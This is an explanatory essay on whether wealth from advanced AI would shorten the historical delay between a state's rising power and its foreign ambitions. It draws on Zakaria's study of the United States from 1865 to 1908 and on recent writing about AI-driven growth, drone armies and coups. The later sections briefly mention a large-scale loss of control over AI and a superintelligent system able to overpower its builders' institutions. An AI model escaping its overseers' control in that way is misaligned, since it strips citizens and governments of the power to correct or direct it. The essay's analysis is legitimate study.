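# Would an AI windfall shorten the delay between a state's power and its ambitions?

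## Why growing wealth took time to widen a state's aims

Scholars of international relations have long argued that a state's ambitions abroad grow as its power grows. Historians have added that the ambitions often grow late, sometimes decades after the state has the wealth to pay for them. The lag is the time between a rise in a state's relative capability (its wealth and strength compared with those of other states) and a matching expansion of its aims abroad. Aims here are the goals a government actually pursues with its diplomats, money and armed forces, which may differ from what its leaders privately want. In the United States after the Civil War, leaders wanted much more than their government pursued.

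Whether advanced AI would shorten the delay between a state's power and its ambitions depends on what caused that delay in the past. An AI windfall is a gain in wealth and capability from advanced AI that is large enough to change a state's standing among its rivals, arrives over years rather than the decades that industrialisation took, and is available for the state to use. A boom that every country shared equally would not count. Nor would profits that stay with AI companies, because they make a country richer without adding to its government's resources.

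### The claim that stronger states want more

In *War and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Gilpin (1981) used the economics of consumer choice to explain why power widens a state's aims. He treated a state much like a household, which buys more of most things when its income rises. A government divides its resources between security and welfare, and the country's wealth limits how much of each it can have. When wealth grows, that limit moves outward (a shift in the production-possibility frontier) and the government chooses more of both. Changing the international order also costs a strong state less, relative to its means, than it costs a weak one, so by the law of demand the strong state will want more change.

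In the chapter *Growth and Expansion* (1981), Gilpin argued that a state goes on expanding until the marginal cost of further change equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. He expected the marginal cost to fall at first, because of economies of scale, and then rise, so that a rising state's control over its surroundings would tend to grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. In his account, expansion can mean seeking territory, influence over how other states behave, or influence over the world economy. He thought the last had become steadily more important in modern times.

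This claim is loose. A larger bundle could consist mostly of schools and pensions, and Gilpin wrote that power and security are seldom a state's highest goals. By a "law" he meant a general tendency that other developments can counteract, and he offered his scheme as a plausible account, not as a set of tested hypotheses. Much also depends on whether expansion benefits the powerful groups in a society, who push for it if it does and resist if it harms them. He concluded that nobody can predict whether a state that could change the system will try. The model also does not specify timing. It compares a state before and after it has grown stronger, but the new aims could follow in two years or in forty.

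The historian Paul Kennedy described this delay in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which traced five centuries of great-power competition. In *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies*, a largely hostile review, the economist Rostow (1988) reduced Kennedy's generalisations to three: economic strength helps to determine a state's position in the international system; over the long run, states rise and fall with their relative place in the world economy; and there is a time lag between changes in a nation's relative economic strength and changes in its military and territorial influence. In the New Statesman (2023), Kennedy still stood by the link between productive capacity and power, and recalled Lenin asking in 1918 whether the relative strength of the powers could possibly stay the same for another ten or twenty years.

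Kennedy observed the lag across many cases, with no fixed length and no single cause. As Rostow notes, he thought the evidence too conflicting to establish a law. He named geography, military organisation, national morale and alliances as further influences but did not follow them up systematically. A study of one country by the political scientist and journalist Fareed Zakaria is the obvious place to look for a cause.

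### The United States from 1865 to 1908

Zakaria (1999), in *From Wealth to Power*, asked why the richest country in the world spent the late nineteenth century as a minor power. According to figures from the book quoted in David Gordon's *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (The Mises Review, 1998), the American economy grew by an average of 5 percent a year between 1873 and 1913, while Britain's grew by 1.6 percent. Over forty years, those rates would make the American economy about seven times larger and nearly double the British one. By 1885 the United States had overtaken Britain as the world's largest manufacturer, but around 1890 its army ranked fourteenth, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's. Between 1865 and 1890 the United States acquired Alaska, the Midway Islands and basing rights in Samoa, while Britain and France each took more than three million square miles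 of new colonies.

European statesmen called a rich country's failure to turn its money into influence the Dutch disease, after the eighteenth-century Netherlands. Zakaria explains the American case by distinguishing national power, meaning all of a country's resources, from state power, meaning the part its government can extract and use. Presidents and foreign ministers have only that "fraction of national power" to use in dealing with the outside world, according to a line of his quoted in The Mises Review. They therefore widen their country's aims when they perceive a relative increase in state power, and a rise in national power alone is not enough. He called the theory state-centred realism, and he judged a state's strength by how much its government takes on, how freely it can act against pressure from society, how united it is, and how well it can raise and administer resources.

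A low tax take can keep a rich country's government small compared with its rivals', but it cannot by itself explain why a state's aims would stay flat through twenty-five years of very fast growth. If a government takes a fixed 3 percent of national income and the economy doubles, its revenue doubles, and its power should too. Either the fraction of income the government took was falling, as it presumably did when the Union demobilised its Civil War army, or the people who wanted to use the money abroad could not get control of it. Most of the evidence in the book concerns control of the resources more than their amount.

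To test the theory, Zakaria collected 54 opportunities for the United States to expand its influence between 1865 and 1908, in places including Canada, the Dominican Republic and Iceland. He divided them at 1889, the year Benjamin Harrison became president. The Foundation for Economic Education's review, *From Wealth to Power* (1999), reports how many the country took up in each period.

| Period | Opportunities | Taken | Share taken | Most important cases |
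|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–1889 | 22 | 6 | 27% | Purchase of Alaska (1867); start of an ocean-going navy in the 1880s |
| 1889–1908 | 32 | 25 | 78% | Annexation of Hawaii; Puerto Rico, Cuba and the Philippines taken from Spain in 1898 |

The jump from about a quarter to more than three quarters is large enough that a few disputed codings would not erase it. Its cause is harder to determine.

### What held the government back, and what changed

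The Senate is the obstacle mentioned most often in accounts of the book. William Henry Seward, secretary of state until 1869, had plans for expansion in several directions, and Senator Charles Sumner set out to block them. The philosopher Alan Ryan, in Times Higher Education's *A theory of growing concerns* (1998), describes a personal quarrel between Seward and Sumner alongside an institutional one between Congress and the executive. Late in his term, Seward saw a chance to acquire Cuba but didn't pursue it because he thought Congress would make the effort pointless.

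Friction means any domestic obstacle of this kind that delays or blocks the use of national resources for foreign aims. Staffing was another obstacle. The federal government had few officials, and the parties gave many of the posts to their supporters as rewards, a practice known as the spoils system. Money was a third. State and local governments performed more functions than Washington did and collected much more revenue, as FEE points out, and the war had left the federal government with a larger debt than it had ever carried. But FEE's reviewer accuses Zakaria of plain errors in economic history, including the claim that Congress reduced or abolished the Civil War tariffs once the war was over. If those tariffs stayed in force, Washington was less short of money than Zakaria's account implies, and Congress and the civil service explain even more of the delay.

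Some readers see the friction as a good thing. Gordon, a libertarian, argues in The Mises Review that the framers of the Constitution deliberately made war and annexation difficult, and that their design worked roughly as intended for two decades after the Civil War. He largely agrees with Zakaria about how the delay came about.

Amr Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power* lists the developments Zakaria traces between the late 1870s and the late 1890s: a stronger presidency with emergency powers, civil service reform that weakened the spoils system, a larger foreign service and larger armed forces. Industrialisation drove much of this change. A national economy needed professional administrators, and Congress, whose own bid for supremacy was weakening, became more willing to spend once finances eased in the early 1880s. William McKinley, president from 1897, then expanded executive power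 further than his predecessors had. He sent troops to China against the Boxers without consulting Congress, the first time a president had used force against a recognised government without a declaration of war.

These changes did not give Washington a state like Germany's or France's. Ryan, in Times Higher Education, reads the argument as saying that a modest improvement in general competence and a decisive transfer of foreign policy to the executive were enough for American aims to widen. On his reading, the United States did not have to build a large modern state first, which matters for any attempt to generalise from its case.

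### Between the wish and the act

In this period of American history, much of the delay came between leaders wanting to expand and being able to, rather than from ambitions that grew slowly as the country grew rich. According to Zakaria, presidents and their advisers tried to extend American influence when they saw the country's relative economic power growing, but they often had to give up because they lacked a government that could carry out their plans. Beisner, in *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, calls Seward the arch-expansionist of the 1860s and credits Theodore Roosevelt with fulfilling his dreams some forty years later. Ryan goes further back and mentions a long tradition of Americans coveting most of the Caribbean islands.

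If the lag between a state's power and its ambitions exists because ambitions form slowly, through new generations or new ideas, faster growth and better administration may do little to shorten it. If it exists because officials already want more but cannot get legislative approval or funding, removing those obstacles will shorten it, possibly by a lot.

Zakaria's material suggests four stages in the delay, though he does not separate them himself: growth, government access to the resources, leaders' recognition of the new power, and political authorisation. These stages can move at different speeds.

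The American economy grew quickly before the country's aims widened. By 1885, about twenty years after the Civil War and thirteen before the war with Spain, the United States led the world in manufacturing.

Access, meaning the state's ability to put the country's wealth to use, took longer. It depended on taxes, officials, ships and trained diplomats, which the state built up piecemeal from the late 1870s to the late 1890s. Sabet describes this by quoting the phrase "state building as patchwork". Growth contributed to access, since a bigger economy produced both the revenue and the demand for professional officials.

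Recognition is the stage with the least evidence. The theory requires leaders to perceive that the state has become stronger, and their perceptions can lag behind the facts. Gilpin made a related point about other countries' perceptions when he distinguished power from prestige, the reputation for power. The two can differ for years, until a successful use of force makes the reputation match the power. Recognition can also come before the means, as it did with Seward. The reviews of Zakaria's book give little information about when particular presidents revised their view of what the government could do, so any estimate of how long this stage took would be a guess.

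Authorisation is permission to act, from a legislature, a court, a party or the voters. In the 1860s the Senate withheld it, and even in 1899, after the United States had won the war with Spain, the Senate only narrowly approved the peace treaty. President McKinley had already decided to take the Philippines when he put two opponents of empire on the delegation that negotiated the treaty, to look hesitant. Beisner records that senators approved it after the shock of news that fighting had broken out between American and Filipino forces. A year later, McKinley acted in China without seeking authorisation.

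The stages overlapped, and occasionally an acquisition went through early, as Alaska's did in 1867 at the height of the quarrel between Seward and the Senate. Speeding up one stage shortens the whole delay only if that stage was holding up the rest. Even if American industry had grown at 8 percent a year in the 1870s, Seward's successors would still have needed senators' votes. Over a longer period, faster growth might well have helped by bringing forward the revenue and the civil service that industrialisation produced anyway. Anyone who claims that a new source of wealth will shorten the delay therefore has to specify which stage it shortens.

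### How well the explanation stands up

Zakaria set his theory against defensive realism, which holds that states mainly seek security and expand when they feel threatened. In his summary, quoted in an academic review of *From Wealth to Power*, states expand "because they can" according to the older realism he wants to rescue, and "because they must" according to defensive realism.

The most direct challenge comes from *Realism and America's Rise* (Lynn-Jones, 1998), an essay in *International Security*. Lynn-Jones was persuaded by Zakaria's argument that the United States sought a larger role when its leaders saw American power increase. But he found Zakaria's attack on defensive realism more stimulating than convincing, which leaves threats a larger part in explaining expansion than Zakaria gives them.

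Zakaria already answers this in the book. The United States pulled back when it faced threats from abroad after the Civil War, and it expanded in the 1890s, when it faced no serious ones. According to Sabet, Zakaria counted 15 of the 22 cases before 1889 as support for his own theory and two as support for defensive realism, and found five too unclear to assign. He also distrusts the concept of threat, because almost any government can describe its expansion as self-defence, as Stalin did when he took eastern Poland. That makes a theory based on threat hard to test.

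That reply is a good one, but if leaders can stretch the word "threat" to cover whatever they like, a historian's verdict that the 1890s contained no serious threat is a matter of judgement too. The claim that threats led to retreat also rests on cases whose coding is open to dispute. Beisner, a historian of the period, rejects the view that Seward was retreating when he waited before forcing France out of Mexico, and he doubts that Washington backed down in the Venezuela crisis of 1895–96. He also asks why anyone should have to choose between the two explanations. A government may need both the means to act and a reason for acting, and the American record looks compatible with that. Beisner thinks Zakaria neglects ideas and ideology as well, and other explanations of ambition do deserve separate treatment.

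Several reviewers suspect that the theory is true by definition. In Times Higher Education, Ryan reduces it to the near-tautology that resources support expansion to the extent that a government can use them for expansion. Gordon complains that Zakaria counts decisions both to expand and not to expand as successes for the same theory, and concludes that the scoring is worthless. Gordon overstates the problem, because a theory that predicts restraint from weak governments can fairly count restraint as a success if there is separate evidence that the government was weak. Zakaria has some separate evidence in the state of the civil service, the army and the diplomatic corps. His evidence from the Senate is weaker, because he uses its refusals both to show that the state was weak and as the failures that the weakness is supposed to explain.

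James K. Polk's presidency is harder for Zakaria to explain. FEE's reviewer points out that Polk's administration pursued expansion vigorously in the 1840s with a far weaker national government than Grover Cleveland's in the 1880s, which Zakaria considers still too weak to expand. A strong administrative state therefore cannot have been necessary for all kinds of expansion. Polk's expansion was overland, while Roosevelt's needed a fleet, which may account for some of the difference. A determined president with a willing Congress may also be able to do a great deal with a small bureaucracy, which would again suggest that authorisation was the stage that mattered.

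Sabet instead attributes some of the thirty-year delay to exhaustion after the Civil War. The United States had just fought the bloodiest war in its history and was absorbing a defeated South whose whole way of life had changed. A generation seems to him a short time for a nation to recover from that and form a common identity. The war had also shown that Washington could extract enormous resources when it chose to, so a stronger presidency might not have shortened the delay caused by exhaustion. He adds that Zakaria at one point concedes that the postwar depression, an economic cause rather than an institutional one, dampened enthusiasm for extending American influence into Cuba.

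The 54 opportunities all come from one country with one constitution, and in Zakaria's arrangement the strength of the state changes only once, around 1889, so they also can't be treated as 54 separate experiments. Anything else that changed in the same years would fit the numbers equally well. Zakaria chose the United States because he considered the gap between its power and its interests highly unusual, and he compares it with a Europe in which statesmen expected wealth to become influence as a matter of course. A government that already taxes heavily, commands a large administration and answers to no independent legislature might have shown hardly any lag. Ryan notes that, even for the United States, Zakaria concedes his theory is of little use for the 1930s, when the country had far more state power than in 1898 but kept its aims abroad small.

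Zakaria wrote about steel and railways, and Gilpin about empires and industrial nations. Applying either argument to an AI windfall is an inference, and it is weakest on speed. The American civil service and navy grew over about twenty years, partly because industry was creating the need and the revenue for them. A windfall that arrived in five years might far outpace state-building, or AI might do much of the administrative work that the American government had to wait for people to learn.

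## The case that advanced AI would shorten the delay

The argument for a shorter delay is that AI would shorten each of its four stages. It would speed up growth, supply officials and soldiers without decades of recruitment, help leaders notice sooner that their country had pulled ahead, and reduce the number of people who could refuse to cooperate. American expansion had to wait for factories, clerks, ships and senators' votes, so a government that could get these quickly, or manage without them, should widen its aims sooner.

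No author appears to have made this whole argument. Writers on AI and security have defended its steps separately, usually while warning about war, dictatorship or defeat in a race with China, and the claim that AI would shorten the delay is an inference from their work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to combining the steps. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) covers rapid growth, drone armies, AI advice on strategy and the danger of a few people controlling an army by themselves. It also warns that countries could use an advantage in AI to gain power over others. But Amodei worries mostly about autocracies, and he doesn't claim that a democracy's aims abroad would expand sooner than they used to.

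### Faster growth and a short lead

Amodei suggests that AI may make sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year possible. An economy growing that fast doubles in about four to seven years. The United States averaged 5 percent a year after 1873, and its economy took fourteen years to double.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think industry could grow faster still. Machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so an economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, that limit would disappear, and factories could build more factories. In one of their illustrations, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them are doing so, which doubles the number of factories about every two and a half years. This growth is in physical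 output, which can grow much faster than measured GDP. Their scenario also requires far better robots than those of 2025, whose dexterity they compared to that of an extremely drunk person. Economists' growth models differ on how much of this growth a real economy would achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think one country could quickly outgrow its rivals, because whichever country waived its permitting rules and built as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. They think that country might well be an autocracy.

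The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early account of how much a short lead might matter in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He claimed that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved explosively. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

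His numbers are roughly consistent. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, about ten times the old pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth the 20 or 30 years that the coalition had. A lead of months would require much faster progress to be worth as much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei similarly compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War.

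The Gulf War is less helpful as evidence about timing, because the coalition's members had spent decades buying their equipment and training people to use it, whereas a lead in AI begins as software. Aschenbrenner answers that superhuman hacking and a limited number of drones might be enough before anyone had deployed the technology widely. He also thinks that the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, a short lead would matter most against countries without nuclear weapons. The Gulf War also ended with Iraq out of Kuwait and its government still in office, so a crushing advantage was compatible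 with limited aims.

### Machine officials and soldiers

The United States took about twenty years to assemble the navy, diplomats and civil servants that its expansion needed. AI systems would arrive already trained, and their owner could copy them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise expects automated labour to become a source of economic strength, and AI a means of dominating rivals militarily.

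The evidence is more concrete for soldiers than for officials. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes weapons that already exist and need no superhuman AI. One is the Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside piloted ones. Its maker claimed it could build several hundred a year at $2 million to $5 million each. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months. The claim and the target show intended speed more than achieved speed. Amodei's 100 million geniuses are an illustration, and he gives no example of a ministry that AI already runs.

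If a company owns the advanced AI systems, they add to national power, in Zakaria's terms, but not to state power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove bureaucracy that makes advanced AI needlessly hard for officials to use. Their advice assumes that governments won't adopt AI automatically.

### Seeing the advantage sooner

Leaders act on the power they think they have. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that advises a government on geopolitical strategy. Such an adviser might also keep a running estimate of the country's power relative to its rivals. This is an inference, since Amodei is concerned with the quality of the advice and doesn't discuss how long leaders take to notice a change in their power.

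Politicians seem to be paying attention early. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable people at most mental work). Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump insisting that the United States is "leading China, and all others". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei reports that policymakers became more willing to act after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview exposed serious cybersecurity risks, though he thinks their first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he isn't neutral about the model's importance.

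It is easier for governments to know that AI matters than to know how far ahead they are. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger. One of them might also have been hit by a cyberattack without knowing it. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction.

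Recognition therefore looks like the weakest part of the case. Better analysis might help leaders recognize their state's new power sooner, but power from AI is harder to measure, which might delay recognition by as much. Leaders could also believe in a lead they don't have, and their aims would then widen before their power grew.

### Fewer people to persuade

An army of machines needs fewer volunteers or conscripts, and fewer families lose someone when it fights. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this makes it politically easier to start a war and reduces public backlash to wars of aggression against weaker opponents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument and refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems. Of the arguments about consent, this one bears most directly on aims abroad.

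Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe an effect that could partly offset this. A country that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers may attack civilians instead, through terrorism or assassination. The attacking country's public would then suffer losses after all and might turn against the war.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's help. Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and officials can delay or leak. Amodei is writing about repression at home, but soldiers and officials can obstruct a foreign war in the same ways.

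Katzke and Futerman (2024) go furthest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that an American project to build superintelligence before China does, meant to defend liberal democracy against authoritarianism, could destroy it at home. They grant the project's supporters two assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. But a system able to defeat rival great powers could also overpower the institutions of the country that built it. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of American society, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Racing makes the danger worse because the builders would work quickly and in secret, with little time for political oversight.

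*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version written for AI Frontiers, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with artificial superintelligence, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. It concludes that the traditional limits on executive power would become "merely advisory".

Congress and the courts kept their powers throughout America's atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but this counterexample is weak against the kind of system that Katzke and Futerman assume. Drones and surveillance systems could control a country's own cities with very few people involved, whereas atomic bombs needed people to operate them and were of little use for that purpose.

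How suddenly the system arrives matters more. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. By the same reasoning, courts, legislatures and police forces would have time to acquire their own AI. Work on "gradual disempowerment" and the "intelligence curse" describes people losing influence more slowly, as their governments come to need them less.

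Katzke and Futerman model states as seeking survival and deliberately leave out any pursuit of hegemony, so they don't predict that a government free of Congress would want more abroad. A fight over who controls the system might even keep the country busy at home, as the aftermath of the Civil War may have done. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether the winner of an AI race could remain internally stable.

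### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a state's aims take 25 years from the start of the boom to catch up with the rise in its power, in four consecutive stages. Suppose also that AI shortens every stage except recognition. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Years without AI | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10 | 3 |
| Access to the resources | 8 | 1 |
| Recognition | 4 | 4 |
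| Authorisation | 3 | 1 |
| Total lag | 25 | 9 |

The lag falls by almost two thirds. Recognition's share of the delay rises from 16 percent to 44 percent, making it the longest stage. Cutting it to one year would bring the total down to six years. The total would instead be 16 years if machine officials disappointed and access still took eight years, or 11 if the legislature kept its full three-year hold. Overlapping stages, like those in the American case, would shorten all these totals.

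For a modern great power, the delay may already be shorter than twenty-five years. The newsletter Nonzero (2026) lists American uses of force abroad from Grenada in 1983 to the attack on Iran in June 2025 and the invasion of Venezuela in January 2026. A government that uses force this readily has less delay for AI to remove than Seward's did.

The delay can also be measured by how much a state's output grows before its aims catch up with its starting position, and by that measure AI could lengthen it. Suppose that output doubled every 25 years before AI and doubles every two years with it. Output would have doubled once during the old 25-year lag, but it would double 4.5 times during the nine-year lag with AI, growing almost 23-fold. The state's aims would widen 16 years sooner and still trail much further behind what it could do.

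Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 percent a year, which is far above Amodei's range but close to the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's factory illustration. But with a nine-year lag, aims fall further behind than before whenever growth exceeds about 8 percent a year. At Amodei's 10 to 20 percent, the lag would span 1.2 to 2.4 doublings.

In a passage on "asymmetric acceleration", MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology has much the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. They compare living through a century of progress in ten years to living through it at the normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Legislatures with fixed calendars, and leaders who have to read and think, would fall behind technology even if they worked somewhat faster.

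The best measure depends on who is using it. Calendar time matters most to a neighbouring government that wants to build alliances or negotiate a treaty, and it would have nine years instead of 25. The number of doublings indicates how much unused power has built up, and therefore how far a new leader or a sudden crisis could widen the state's aims in one step. Output is only a proxy for relative power, since rivals' economies may be growing too.

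### What each link has to establish

The conclusion follows only if the executive also needs less consent for foreign policy. Coups and mass surveillance concern control over a country's own people, and an executive could gain much of that control while still needing allies, bases or a legislature's money to act abroad. The people who still decide must also want more than the state already pursues, as Seward clearly did in the 1860s.

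Today's advocates of an American lead describe their aims as defensive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attribute competition between states to the need for security rather than a desire for dominance. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI with them. In return, they would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules, backed by American military power. Even if the motive is defensive, deciding which technologies every other country may build is a very broad aim. Foreign governments might expect worse, including what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival. An American promise would not settle that fear if power itself could change what the United States wanted, which is the type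 shift problem.

Leaders have to recognize their state's lead while it still exists. If they need four years to believe in it and rivals catch up in three, they will miss the opportunity. Machine officials and soldiers would shorten the delay only if the government could control them and they filled the particular shortages that were holding it back, since more analysts won't help a state that is short of ships.

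The growth has to amount to an AI windfall, a gain that rivals don't match and that the government can use.

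## The case that AI wealth would turn into usable power slowly

A country could lead the world in AI for years before it received a windfall from it. Its firms would first have to use better AI to produce extra output. That output would have to exceed what rivals gained from the same technology, and the government would then have to obtain a share of it. If these steps are slow, AI will transform research laboratories long before it transforms states, and states' foreign aims may widen at roughly the same pace as in the past.

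Jacob Stokes defends a version of this view in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists or is close, and argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance from having it. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. One of the five ways he expects AGI to affect the balance of power is a large-scale loss of control over the AI itself, which could leave its owner weaker.

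### From better AI to a richer country

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a well-known account of the first delay. They separate progress in AI methods from the products that firms build with them, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Even when methods improve very fast, the spread depends on how quickly organisations change their habits and rules. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, with new layouts and differently trained workers.

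Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that good test results can mislead. The health-records company Epic built a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. Where mistakes can kill people, users and regulators have good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to great powers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one useful in most industries, through their whole economy. Inventing it first, or dominating the newest industry, matters less. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries,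 helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. By Ding's reasoning, the country that gains most from AI will be the one with the most firms able to use it, which may not be the one with the best laboratories.

China seems to expect AI wealth to turn into usable power slowly. According to a Federation of American Scientists (2026) account of a panel on AGI, China's AI Plus strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, while American firms often emphasise frontier breakthroughs. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the two countries with the best models will necessarily benefit most economically.

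Early measurements fit the slow view. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in occupations where chatbots should be useful, to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the economists found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. This is good evidence that wide use can come well before large gains. But the surveys come from 2023 and 2024, before firms could buy AI agents able to finish long tasks alone, so we can infer little from them about how large the gains from agents will be.

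Historical comparisons also suggest that AI wealth would turn into usable power slowly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that industrialisation was revolutionary because of how much it eventually changed, but that the changes came in waves over decades. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations in international security that, unlike bombs or missiles, do no physical damage themselves.

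These comparisons are weaker if AI can do the adapting. A capable enough AI might do much of the work of redesigning a factory and retraining its workers, which an electric motor could not do. A firm that could hire an AI worker as it hires a person, and let it learn the job, would have less need to reorganise first. Some delays would still remain, because even if an AI planned a better hospital overnight, doctors, insurers and regulators would have to accept the plan, and someone would have to build any new wing.

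### Growth that speeds up as an economy grows

Tom Davidson explores a much faster route to power in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

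When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so if American output is eight times British output today, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this if it automated physical as well as mental work. Machines could then build more machines, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's factories, and Davidson thinks growth would get faster as the economy got bigger.

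The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to output, so that output increases by kY² per unit of time. The solution is

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose that k is 0.01, time runs in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger economy begins by growing at 2 percent a year and the smaller one at 1 percent.

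| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.0 |
| 45 | 20.00 | 1.82 | 11.0 |
| 49 | 100.00 | 1.96 | 51.0 |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth up to some earlier point, before physical limits take over. After 20 years the ratio has risen only from 2 to 2.7, and a neighbour would have seen little to worry about. Most of the leader's relative gain over the first 40 years comes in the last ten. But this timing depends entirely on k, and if k were ten times larger, the same 40 years of growth would take four.

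Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He estimates that one country could end up with nearly all of the world's output only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds such fast growth plausible because he thinks mental labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

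The formula treats each country as if it grew on its own. But countries trade, so Davidson argues that the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

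Davidson thinks it plausible that the United States would cross that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. The estimate works if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73 percent, since a share that starts at a quarter cannot itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, and China could cross the threshold itself if it took the lead in AI.

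Self-sufficiency is harder because no country makes everything that growth requires, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries. If the United States were cut off from the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade, since its share would be unchanged even if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. He thinks the sacrifice might be brief, perhaps a few weeks of slower growth.

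That depends on growth already being explosive. If output doubled every year, an economy that had lost two thirds of its output would recover in about 19 months. At the 10 to 20 percent annual growth that Amodei considers possible, recovery would take six to twelve years, a wait few governments would willingly accept.

Davidson worries most that other countries will copy the leader's technology. A leader has to discover new technology, while the countries behind it can imitate, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by including a graph in the announcement that showed the model performed better when given more computing power to answer. Foreign customers can train their own models on an American model's outputs, and buyers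 can take robots and chips apart to copy them.

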